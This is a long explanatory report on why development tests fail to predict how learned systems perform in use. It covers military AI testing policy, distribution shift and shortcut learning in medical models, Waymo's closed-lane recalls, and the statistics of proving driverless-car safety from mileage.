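Independent testing matters more when outsiders can't see the evidence. In the United States much of that work falls to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is separate from the services that buy the weapons. Under the directive, the office oversees standards for realistic tests, judges whether major systems meet them and decides what data to collect after fielding. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support, arguing that the office duplicated work done elsewhere. The services run their own tests, but they also want their programmes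 to succeed. The cut came as the number of systems with learned components was growing.

### Fielding early or waiting

CSIS argues for speed because Russia learns from every engagement, and says that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". Soldiers can die without a useful weapon that a slow process has delayed, and drones can take over some of the most dangerous jobs. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee likewise criticises the slow purchase of new technology and the "slow and incomplete" use of lessons from recent wars.

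Hegseth has set up the Autonomous Warfare Command on the basis of this argument. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it will bring engineers and front-line units together so that they can adapt equipment quickly. The command is due to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

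Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) set out much of the opposing case in a letter to Hegseth, warning that weaker reviews could lead to attacks on friendly troops and civilians, and that an allied country might respond by closing its bases or airspace to US forces. That possibility would give an enemy a reason to cause such an accident by deceiving a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too soon, so haste is a military risk as well as a moral one.

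Congress has considered firmer limits, including a Senate provision to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The House version was less specific and deferred more to the Pentagon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

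The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because CSIS recommends that the United States gain its early experience in training and exercises. That would let engineers find many faults without endangering civilians, although an exercise can't fully reproduce a determined enemy. Beyond exercises, the case for early use depends heavily on what the software does. If a soldier picks out a tank in an open field and the guidance software loses it, usually only a drone is wasted, and the video often shows what went wrong, so early fielding can teach engineers a lot. If software wrongly identifies a person in a crowded city, a family may be killed and the army may never learn of the mistake, so early fielding may teach engineers very little.

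## Why does a good result in development not settle how a system will do in the open world?

An enemy can make a detector's measured failure rate obsolete by supplying more of the inputs it gets wrong. A hard winter, a new hospital or a season of roadworks can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Pai's formula for the probability of failure, given earlier, shows why. With harm added, it becomes a formula for risk:

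risk = Σ P(s) · F(s) · H(s)

The sum runs over every kind of situation s. P(s) is how often that kind occurs, F(s) is how often the component fails in it, and H(s) is the average harm from such a failure. A test in development usually measures Σ P_test(s) · F(s), where P_test(s) is how often each kind occurs in the test set, which depends on where and when the developers collected their data. The test also tends to leave out harm, so a stop sign missed at an empty junction counts the same as one missed outside a school.

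Suppose a component fails in one of every 100,000 ordinary situations, which make up 99.9 per cent of the total, and in one of every 10 situations of a rare kind, which make up the other 0.1 per cent. Suppose the rare kind's share then grows to 0.3 per cent.

| Per million situations | Ordinary | Rare | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the test | 999,000, with 10 failures | 1,000, with 100 failures | 110 |
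| In use | 997,000, with 10 failures | 3,000, with 300 failures | 310 |

The component now fails about 2.8 times as often, although nobody has changed the model. Its accuracy has fallen only from 99.989 to 99.969 per cent, which few people would notice. If a failure in the rare kind of case also does ten times as much harm as an ordinary failure, the rare kind accounts for 99 per cent of the risk even at the original frequencies.

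A test could easily miss this, because a sample of 10,000 situations would contain about ten of the rare kind and have a one-in-three chance of showing no failures. Halving the failure rate in ordinary situations would prevent only five of the 110 failures. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) similarly warn that average scores on fixed datasets can hide poor performance in particular places.

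### How conditions change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used in development and the data a system receives in use. The simplest form is a change in the mix of inputs, as when a taxi fleet expands from Phoenix to Denver and encounters more snow. If the engineers already know how often the detector fails in snow, they can recalculate its overall failure rate using the new frequency of snow. They can't do this if they have never measured its performance in snow.

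The link between an input and the right answer can also change. In September 2023 the Welsh government cut the default speed limit on most streets with street lights from 30 to 20 miles per hour. A component that had learned to read "street lights and no sign" as 30 would have become wrong overnight, even on identical images. Retesting it on the old labelled images would not reveal the problem, because the labels would be out of date too.

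In the open world, a system can meet kinds of situation that nobody included when assessing it in development. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are safe. Engineers can test the known unsafe scenarios directly, but they have to search for the unknown ones. Hodge and colleagues point out that this search is hard partly because hazards come from combinations. An obstacle may be dangerous only when other obstacles are in particular places. A scene with ten features, each with ten possible settings, has ten billion combinations.

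People also change their behaviour in response to the system. Pedestrians who learn that driverless cars always stop may step out in front of them more often. In a hospital, a doctor who heeds an early warning may treat a patient in time to prevent the illness, and the warning will then look like a false alarm in the records. If engineers retrain the model on those records, it may wrongly learn that such patients are safe.

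### Accidental cues

Training rewards any pattern that predicts the labels, even one that has nothing to do with the disease or object in question. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a model on X-rays from two American institutions. About 34 per cent of patients at one had pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent at the other. A program that ignored the lungs and rated every patient from the institution with more pneumonia as more likely to be ill would have scored 0.86 on the area-under-the-curve scale described earlier, where guessing scores 0.5.

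Models could identify almost perfectly which institution an X-ray came from, partly from the metal marker that technicians use to show left and right. The pneumonia model scored 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two institutions but 0.82 on X-rays from a third. It had probably learned something real about pneumonia, since 0.82 is far better than guessing, but part of its apparent skill came from recognising the institution.

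Testing on held-out images from the same hospitals doesn't expose this fault, because those images contain the same cues. External validation, which tests a model at sites that had no part in its development, is much better at exposing it. Models don't always do worse at outside sites. In Zech and colleagues' study, they did significantly worse at the outside hospital in three of five comparisons.

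A model can also perform unevenly across patient groups within one hospital. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested a model for reading chest X-rays on five collections of images from around the world. Its overall accuracy was close to that of radiologists, but it missed disease more often than they did in groups that medicine has historically served badly, with Black women among the worst affected. The model's internal data also contained much information about patients' age, sex and race. The model could have used this information as a shortcut in its diagnoses, though its presence doesn't prove that it did. A hospital that mostly treats patients from these groups should expect the model to miss disease more often than the published average.

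### A sepsis warning that did worse in a new hospital

The best-known medical example is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large American supplier of patient-record software, developed it using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health organisations between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported that the model scored 0.76 to 0.83 on the same area-under-the-curve scale.

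Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, it would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays, 18 per cent of the total, and only 12 per cent of those patients had sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67 per cent. Doctors had failed to give timely antibiotics to only 183 of the patients it caught, so it would have added little to what the staff already knew.

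Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. Changing the alert level can trade false alarms against missed cases, but the area under the curve summarises performance across all alert levels, so such tuning could not have closed the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures.

Part of the gap probably came from how each side defined and timed sepsis, rather than from differences between patients. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, later studied about 77,000 hospital stays at Michigan. The model scored 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole stay. The score fell to 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they counted only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a standard test for infection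 in the blood. The model seems to have relied heavily on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Those signs predict the diagnosis well in old records, but a warning based on them comes too late to help.

Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found that performance also varied within a single hospital network, with scores from 0.55 to 0.73 at nine hospitals. The model tended to do worse where sepsis was more common and patients had more coexisting illnesses, and those hospitals most need a warning.

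Conditions also changed over time. In the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, daily alerts from the model rose by 43 per cent across 24 American hospitals while patient numbers fell by 35 per cent, so alerts per patient more than doubled. Many of these patients were severely ill, so some of the extra alerts may have been useful. But the University of Michigan switched the model off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021).

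In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic was overhauling its sepsis model. Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, made the model less dependent on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before use. The 2021 result is therefore weak evidence of how well current sepsis software works, but it is still a good reason for a hospital to test any such product on its own patients before relying on it.

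### Waymo's cars and closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars have a much stronger record than Epic's model had, but they have repeatedly failed in one rare situation. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to Knutsson's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. Waymo's own account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past signs closing freeway ramps in Phoenix and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them.

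On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and on 8 June its safety board decided on a product recall. A recall of driverless taxis is normally a software update, since the company owns all the cars.

Waymo gave two causes. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. A car with the second fault might drive into a closed lane even if it had correctly identified every cone, so a test of cone detection would not reveal the problem. A recall in May concerned a similar fault. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road might slow down without stopping.

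The new software in Waymo's June remedy improved recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority, which should make failures less frequent. It also slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one, which should reduce the harm from any remaining failures. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made more help available from remote staff. It began updating the cars on 16 June and returning them to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had the new software.

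The problem came back in the autumn, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to the recall documents cited in Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). The last three appear to be the incidents in which cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates that entry to 5 November, but the recall documents and local reporting fit 9 November better.

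The next day a Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break on Interstate 280, and moved briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. In a traffic break, police cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody passes while crews clear the road ahead. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being confused by a first traffic break but slowing down anyway, because drivers obviously shouldn't overtake a police car that is swerving across the road with its lights on.

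California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department cited similar incidents in May and the corrective action that followed. The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo then paused freeway driving in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

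On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the second followed a collision. A Waymo had stopped as an officer directed, but apparently failed to stay stopped when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would normally remember the instruction and wait. Waymo had finished updating the software for this fault on 6 November, but was still working on a remedy for closed lanes when it announced the recalls.

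News reports conflict on how many vehicles were recalled. The June recall covered 3,871, according to both Waymo's filing and NHTSA's letter acknowledging it. These cars had the fifth generation of Waymo's system and were the only ones then able to drive on freeways without a person. The November recalls covered 4,488 vehicles with the fifth and sixth generations, according to Rivers. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* notes that one report also gave 3,871 for November, but that is probably the June figure repeated by mistake.

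The school-bus recall mentioned earlier has a similar history. Under the original fault, a car that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the new software was on all its cars. The remedy therefore didn't eliminate the fault, though it may have made it less common. The fleet has grown since then and more people are watching for violations, so the number of incidents could rise even if each car made the mistake less often.

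### How the crash rate can still be low

Waymo's cars can have a low crash rate and still fail in closed lanes. The company's main comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, so it could not have shown how the cars behave there. It also counts crashes, so it would not include this autumn's closed-lane incidents, which were hazardous even though Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them.

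Waymo's average injury-crash rate would hardly have changed even if some of these incidents had injured someone. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 24 dated incidents from April to November had a one-in-twenty chance of causing an injury. That would add about 1.2 injury crashes to the roughly 182 that Waymo's cars had in their first 271 million miles, an increase of less than 1 per cent. If all the added crashes were serious, the number of serious crashes would rise from 3 to about 4.2, compared with the 58 expected of human drivers. Waymo would still look far safer than human drivers overall, even though road crews faced a danger they had no reason to expect.

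Hogan thinks the cars avoid obstacles well enough that the attempt to pass the police would probably not have ended very badly. That may be right, since the cars rarely hit anything in ordinary traffic. But that record is weak evidence of how well they would avoid workers in a closed lane, who may be beside heavy equipment with their backs to the traffic because they assume nobody will drive there.

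The incidents also came in clusters, with 15 of the 24 happening on just three days. Seven human drivers would be unlikely to drive between the same sort of cones in the same area on the same day, unless the road layout was very confusing. Waymo's cars run largely the same software, so a closure that misleads one car is likely to mislead the next. A fleet can therefore go for months without trouble and then fail several times at one badly marked set of roadworks. The June filing lists these failures but not how many closures the cars handled correctly, so outsiders can't calculate how often the cars fail at closures.

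### How far limits and wider testing help

Developers can reduce the difference between test conditions and real ones by restricting where a system operates. When Waymo had no full remedy for flooded roads, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. NHTSA records that every affected car had these changes by 20 April. A ban on freeway driving is a stronger restriction of the same kind. While it lasts, the cars encounter no closed freeway lanes, however badly the software would handle them.

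Restrictions work well when someone can recognise the excluded condition in advance. A company can keep its cars out of snow or off a freeway with planned roadworks, but it can't rule out a lorry hiding a police officer from view unless its cars avoid every place where an officer might direct traffic. Waymo's cars still drive on city streets, which also have road crews and emergency closures. Keeping them off freeways removes the most dangerous version of the problem, because city speeds are lower, but they can still meet these situations in the city.

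Experience in one place is also some guide to the next. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* uses 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas to estimate each city's crash rate, combining the city's own record with the average across cities. Each city's own record received a weight of between 0.12 and 0.46, so more than half of each estimate came from the average. This method predicted crashes much better than treating each city separately.

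The same study tries to measure how similar cities are, using features such as road layout and the number of pedestrians, so that estimates for a new city can rely most on data from the cities most like it. This should work better than treating all cities alike, but Waymo would need to operate in about twelve cities before there was enough data to check. New software adds to the uncertainty, because a version that is safer on average may still be less safe in one city.

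In medicine, collecting data from many hospitals has a similar benefit. If the training images come from 50 X-ray departments with different markers, one department's marker is a poor shortcut, and the model is more likely to rely on the lungs. But wider collection doesn't remove a cue that all the hospitals share. If doctors everywhere order the same blood test when they suspect sepsis, a model can learn to infer their suspicion from the order and still pass external validation at every site, unless the researchers exclude predictions made after the test was ordered.

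Simulation lets engineers test dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk. Hodge and colleagues use one language model to generate difficult scenarios for an autonomous robot and a second to critique them. The robot then attempts the revised scenarios in a simulator, and the system uses the results to choose between trying variations on a failure and exploring different scenarios. This method found more hazards than the simpler ones they compared it with. Each failure also gives engineers a specific problem to fix and a scenario to rerun after the next software update.

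No simulator can include every relevant detail of the world. It might contain cones, police cars and closed ramps but lack a traffic break if neither the engineers nor the language model thought of one. Even a long search leaves some dangerous situations undiscovered, and engineers can't use the number they have found to work out what share they have missed.

Hogan expects Waymo to solve such problems one at a time, "recall by recall". This may be reasonable when a car hesitates at a broken traffic light, where the first few failures delay other drivers. But on a closed freeway lane, the first failure to cause harm could kill a road worker. The June remedy looked sensible and addressed both causes Waymo had identified, yet cars were entering closed lanes again by October. Waymo should therefore have to show good results on a wide range of closures before its cars return to freeways without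 a driver.

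## How much operating experience is enough to show that a system is safe?

A run of correct decisions limits how high a system's failure rate can plausibly be, but this limit falls slowly as the run gets longer. Suppose Waymo's cars handled 300 closed freeway lanes without an error. A fleet that fails at one closure in 100 would have about a 5 per cent chance of doing that, so the record is fair evidence that the true rate is lower. It is almost no evidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, because showing that would take about 30,000 closures without an error.

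### A record with no failures

Let p be the chance of a failure in any one mile and n the number of miles driven. If the miles are independent of each other, the chance of no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Engineers often ask for 95 per cent confidence, which means rejecting any failure rate that would produce such a good record less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting e^(−pn) to 0.05 gives pn = ln 20, or about 3, so

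upper bound on p ≈ 3 / n

Kalra and Paddock applied this method to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the American research organisation RAND. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. To show that driverless cars do no worse, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

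The problem is older than driverless cars. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contribution to a mailing list for safety engineers, recalls making a similar argument about airliners with Bev Littlewood in 1993. The target for airliners was one accident in a billion flight hours. To show that an aircraft met it, a manufacturer would need, by the formula above, three billion hours without an accident, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Test flights before certification therefore provide almost no evidence that the target is met.

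Derek Jones, a software researcher on the same list, objected that RAND's figures depend on an arbitrarily small fleet. If 100,000 cars each drove for only an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company could prove before mass use, when it has only a test fleet. A company that already carries the public can accumulate miles much faster, as Waymo has, but its passengers and other road users bear the risk while it gathers the evidence.

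### After the first failure

Each failure raises the bound. To calculate it, engineers find the expected number of failures, m, at which the observed number or fewer would occur only 5 per cent of the time, then divide m by the number of miles. For one failure, they solve e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.05, which gives m = 4.74. For two failures, m is 6.30. The table shows the bounds for the 271.3 million driverless miles that Waymo's cars had covered by the end of June 2026.

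| Fatal crashes | m | Upper bound per 100 million miles | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.10 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 2.32 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 2.86 | 711 million |

Kalra and Paddock's report also gives a much larger figure of 11 billion miles. A company's cars would need to drive that far to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that they cause fewer deaths than human drivers, if the true reduction is 20 per cent. For a reduction of 5 per cent, the distance is 215 billion miles. Bigger improvements take far fewer miles to prove. A car with 80 per cent fewer deaths would have an 87 per cent chance of passing the test in the table after 578 million miles, because it would probably have had two deaths or fewer by then.

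### Fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars

Public reports describe two fatal crashes involving driverless Waymos before July 2026. In San Francisco, a speeding Tesla hit a line of waiting cars, and NBC Bay Area reported one death and seven injuries. In Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and another vehicle then struck and killed the rider and drove off, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025).

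Waymo counts three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone in its 271.3 million miles. Two of these are presumably the fatal crashes in San Francisco and Tempe, and the third may also have been fatal, so the total number of fatal crashes is probably two or three. Another death followed in August, after the period Waymo's figures cover. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reports that another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of an empty Waymo.

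None of the cars seems to have caused these deaths, but the crashes still count, because the figures for human drivers include blameless drivers too. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its car, because police records treat human-driven vehicles the same way, so its figures can leave out deaths that a car helps to cause. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo that stopped in a lane of a San Francisco freeway in October 2025 after a routing error. A driver steering round it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The two passengers in the truck reported only back pain, but Waymo would not have counted the crash even if they had died.

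A fair human benchmark is hard to find. RAND's figure of 1.09 counts deaths across all roads and vehicles, whereas the Waymo figure counts vehicles in fatal crashes. The human rate is higher on Waymo's measure. Waymo has published benchmarks for fatal crashes in its research but doesn't yet use them in its regular comparison.

Human drivers in Waymo's cities are in about 21 serious or fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and New York has about 13 serious crashes for each fatal one. If that ratio holds elsewhere, a rough estimate is that human drivers are in about 1.6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or roughly four over the distance Waymo has driven. Over that distance, drivers no safer than average would have two or fewer fatal crashes about one time in five, and three or fewer more than one time in three. Waymo's record is therefore consistent with either a large reduction in deaths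 or no reduction at all.

Dividing miles by deaths can mislead when there are so few deaths. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) quotes Matthew Raifman, a road-safety researcher at Berkeley, who noted that two deaths in 127 million miles was a worse rate than the American average of one in about 80 million. By June 2026, the same calculation gave one fatal crash for every 90 to 136 million miles, which is better than average. The rate could have improved without the cars becoming any safer. Raifman agreed that the mileage was too low for a clear conclusion.

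If the Dallas crash brings the total to three, Waymo will need to reach about 710 million miles without another fatal crash to show a rate below RAND's benchmark, or about 480 million to show one below the rough estimate of 1.6. Its cars drove about 101 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, reaching those totals would take one to three years, or less if the fleet grows as planned. Each further death would increase the mileage needed. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, told Zipper that clear comparisons would take about 2 billion miles.

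Forecasts of this kind quickly become outdated. When Waymo was giving 50,000 rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would need about 20 years to cover 300 million miles. At its recent pace, it would have passed that mark in late summer 2026. However, Koopman's forecast was for 300 million miles without a death, and Waymo's miles have included at least one.

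### Why injuries settle sooner than deaths

The precision of a measured rate depends on the number of events, so more miles help only by producing more events. With x events, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly 1.96/√x in either direction, so a margin of 20 per cent requires 96 events. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate. At the rate of reported injuries, 77 per 100 million miles, 96 injuries would take 125 million miles. Waymo's cars have had about 182 injury crashes, which gives a margin of about 15 per cent.

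In Atlanta, for example, 5.4 million miles were enough for Waymo to show a clear reduction in injury crashes. Over the same distance, human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.2 serious or fatal crashes. Waymo's cars had none, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would also have none about 30 per cent of the time.

Fewer injuries may not mean fewer deaths. Human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for each serious or fatal one, while Waymo's cars have about 60, so Waymo's injury crashes are milder on average. Yet at least two of Waymo's three serious crashes seem to have been fatal. If serious crashes were fatal as often as they are in New York, that would happen by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. Three crashes are a tiny sample, and New York may not be typical, but one plausible explanation is that careful driving can prevent most of the crashes a car would otherwise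 cause, and the ones that remain include those in which someone else is driving at an extreme speed.

Other differences could shift the ratio either way. Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's centre for transport technology, suggested to Zipper that passengers in driverless taxis may be less likely to wear seat belts, which would make crashes deadlier, though Waymo requires passengers to wear them. Waymo's cars have driven mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less, so their injury record is a poor guide to deaths on faster roads. The injury record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars do less harm overall and a reason to expect fewer deaths, but it can't show how many fewer.

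### What engineers believed before the driving

The calculations so far use only miles and failures. Every company that puts a driverless car on the road has other reasons to think it safe, and Bayesian statistics can take those reasons into account. An assessor starts with a degree of belief, called a prior, and updates it as evidence arrives.

An assessor rarely has good grounds for a complete prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires much less information from the assessor. In their main example, the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the car's death rate is at most one-hundredth of the rate for human drivers, and certain that it is no lower than one death in 10¹⁵ miles, since a tyre can always burst. Many priors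 fit those two statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the car after the test.

With no deaths, the worst case is simple. The car has a 90 per cent chance of just meeting the target, ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, and a 10 per cent chance of being just worse than a human driver, at p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. After n miles without a death, the confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver is

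0.9e^(−εn) / (0.9e^(−εn) + 0.1e^(−pn))

An assessor who starts with 90 per cent confidence in the car has odds of 9 to 1 in its favour. Reaching 95 per cent confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the driving only has to multiply the odds by 2.1. That takes 69 million miles, compared with RAND's 275 million. An assessor who starts with 10 per cent confidence has odds of 1 to 9, so the driving has to multiply them by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

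Driving 69 million miles therefore does not provide the same assurance by itself, because most of the confidence existed before the driving began. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this earlier confidence could come from simulation, from the record of similar systems built in the same way, or from a simple safety subsystem that stops the car and uses no machine learning, so that engineers can verify it by conventional methods. The safety subsystem is probably the most promising source for a learned component, but the freeway crash in San Francisco shows that stopping is not always safe.

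The prior in this example is also far too optimistic if it covers all fatal crashes, regardless of fault. A fleet that met the target would average 0.03 deaths in 271.3 million miles, and the chance of two or more would be about 1 in 2,300. Waymo's cars have been in at least two fatal crashes because other people drove badly, and no improvement in Waymo's software will prevent all such crashes. The prior would be more reasonable for deaths that the car itself causes, but an assessor would then need a human benchmark that excludes drivers who were not at fault.

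If deaths do occur, the method requires many more miles than the ordinary calculation. In an example with 43 deaths, it takes 79 billion miles to show that the death rate is 20 per cent below the human rate, compared with 5 to 6.4 billion by other methods. The 10- to 20-fold increase that Zhao and colleagues report applies to that case. In their example with a single death, the method requires 3.9 billion miles, about 3.4 times the 1.15 billion that the bound in the table above would give for the same claim.

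Much of that penalty comes from the assumed floor of one death in 10¹⁵ miles. The method allows for the possibility that a good car is almost perfect, in which case even one death is strong evidence that the car isn't good. Raising the floor to one in 10¹² would cut the mileage required after one death from 3.9 to 2.2 billion miles. Nobody can measure either floor by driving, so an assessor should report how the required mileage changes with the floor.

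The same method also never supports a claim that the car is safer than the original target, however many miles it drives without a death, because the assessor had no grounds beforehand for believing that it was.

### What crash records leave out

An assessor who knows that a failure occurred, but not what kind, can be too confident without realising it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that checks a driverless car's planned movements and either allows them or steps in. The monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a danger. Whether the records distinguish these two errors matters only once the monitor has made one.

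After one error, knowing its type can greatly change how much more evidence an assessor needs. If the monitor missed a danger, a sceptic may think that nearly all of a good monitor's rare errors are false alarms, so the miss is strong evidence against it. The sceptic can't make that argument from a record that lists only "one failure". In one case, after about 900 billion correct decisions and a single error, an assessor who knew the type of error needed about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain the earlier confidence. An assessor who didn't know the type would have asked for about a thousandth as many. If the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor never makes one of the two kinds of error, no amount of later success is enough after an error of that kind.

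These are worst cases, and Salako and Muhammad don't claim that a sensible assessor must be so sceptical. Their examples also concern single decisions, which they don't convert into crashes or miles. But the practical advice is sound, and companies should record the type of each failure. An assessor who lacks that information should calculate the result for every possible combination of failure types and use the least favourable. Public records often lack this information. According to Understanding AI, Tesla redacts almost all the important information from its crash reports to NHTSA, including the description of what happened.

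### Changing software and changing roads

All these formulas assume that the failure rate stays constant and that each mile is an independent trial, but neither assumption holds exactly. Waymo's closed-lane failures came in clusters, and successes cluster too. For example, the fleet drives more than half a million miles on an ordinary day, but if that day is dry, none of those miles test how the cars handle a flood.

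Salako and Muhammad used a model in which the outcome of one decision affects the next to measure how much the assumption of independence matters. Doubt about independence lowered the confidence that an assessor could justify. Beyond a certain point, further success also lowered that confidence, because a very long run without errors could mean that the system had met a long stretch of easy conditions.

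Software updates are a bigger problem for driverless cars. Zipper reports that Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after major updates. This would make it almost impossible to prove from deaths that a version is safe. If Waymo released a major version every three months, each would drive about 50 million miles at the recent pace, far short of the 275 million needed. Injury crashes are common enough to make the test practical. Over 50 million miles, human drivers would have about 190 and Waymo's cars about 34 at their current rate, so even a version twice as bad as the current one would stand out clearly.

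Discarding all earlier experience is also wasteful, since most updates change only part of the software. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of it an assessor can keep. Suppose the old version drove 69 million miles without a death, which was just enough for 95 per cent confidence. The miles that the new version needs then depend on how sure the assessor is that it is no worse:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
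|---|---|
| 100 per cent | None |
| 99 per cent | 19 million |
| 80 per cent | 170 million |

The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles that the old version needed from scratch, because the new version has a weaker starting point. The old version's assessment began with 90 per cent confidence that it met a very demanding target, whereas the new version has only an 80 per cent chance of being no worse than the old. An assessor with separate, direct evidence that the new version meets the target could start from that evidence instead.

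The same calculation applies when a company moves unchanged software to a new city. When the software does change, and the old version has driven an extremely long way without a death, the assessor may believe that the old version was nearly perfect. The main source of doubt is then the small chance that the new version is worse. More miles on the old version can't remove that doubt, but tests that compare the two versions directly might.

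Requiring 99 per cent confidence that an update does no harm is a demanding standard. Waymo's director of safety research told Zipper that every major update goes through road tests, simulation and a review. But the school-bus violations and the closed-lane incidents continued after updates meant to stop them, so a company needs evidence for its belief that a new version is better.

### Simulation in place of miles

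Simulation can supply some of that evidence, because it lets engineers skip the uneventful miles. Suppose a dangerous situation arises once in a million miles and the car causes a death in one of every 100 such cases, which makes one death per 100 million miles. On the road, engineers would need about 300 million miles without a death to show that the rate is no higher than this. In a simulator, 300 runs of the situation without a death would be enough. This works only if the engineers know how often the situation arises on the road and the simulated cars and people behave like real ones.

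By 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation, according to Zhao and colleagues. Adding the two together would be a mistake because a flaw in the simulator can affect all the simulated miles. If the simulator makes pedestrians too easy to see, for example, the safety estimate will be wrong even after ten billion miles, and more misleading because so many miles make it look precise.

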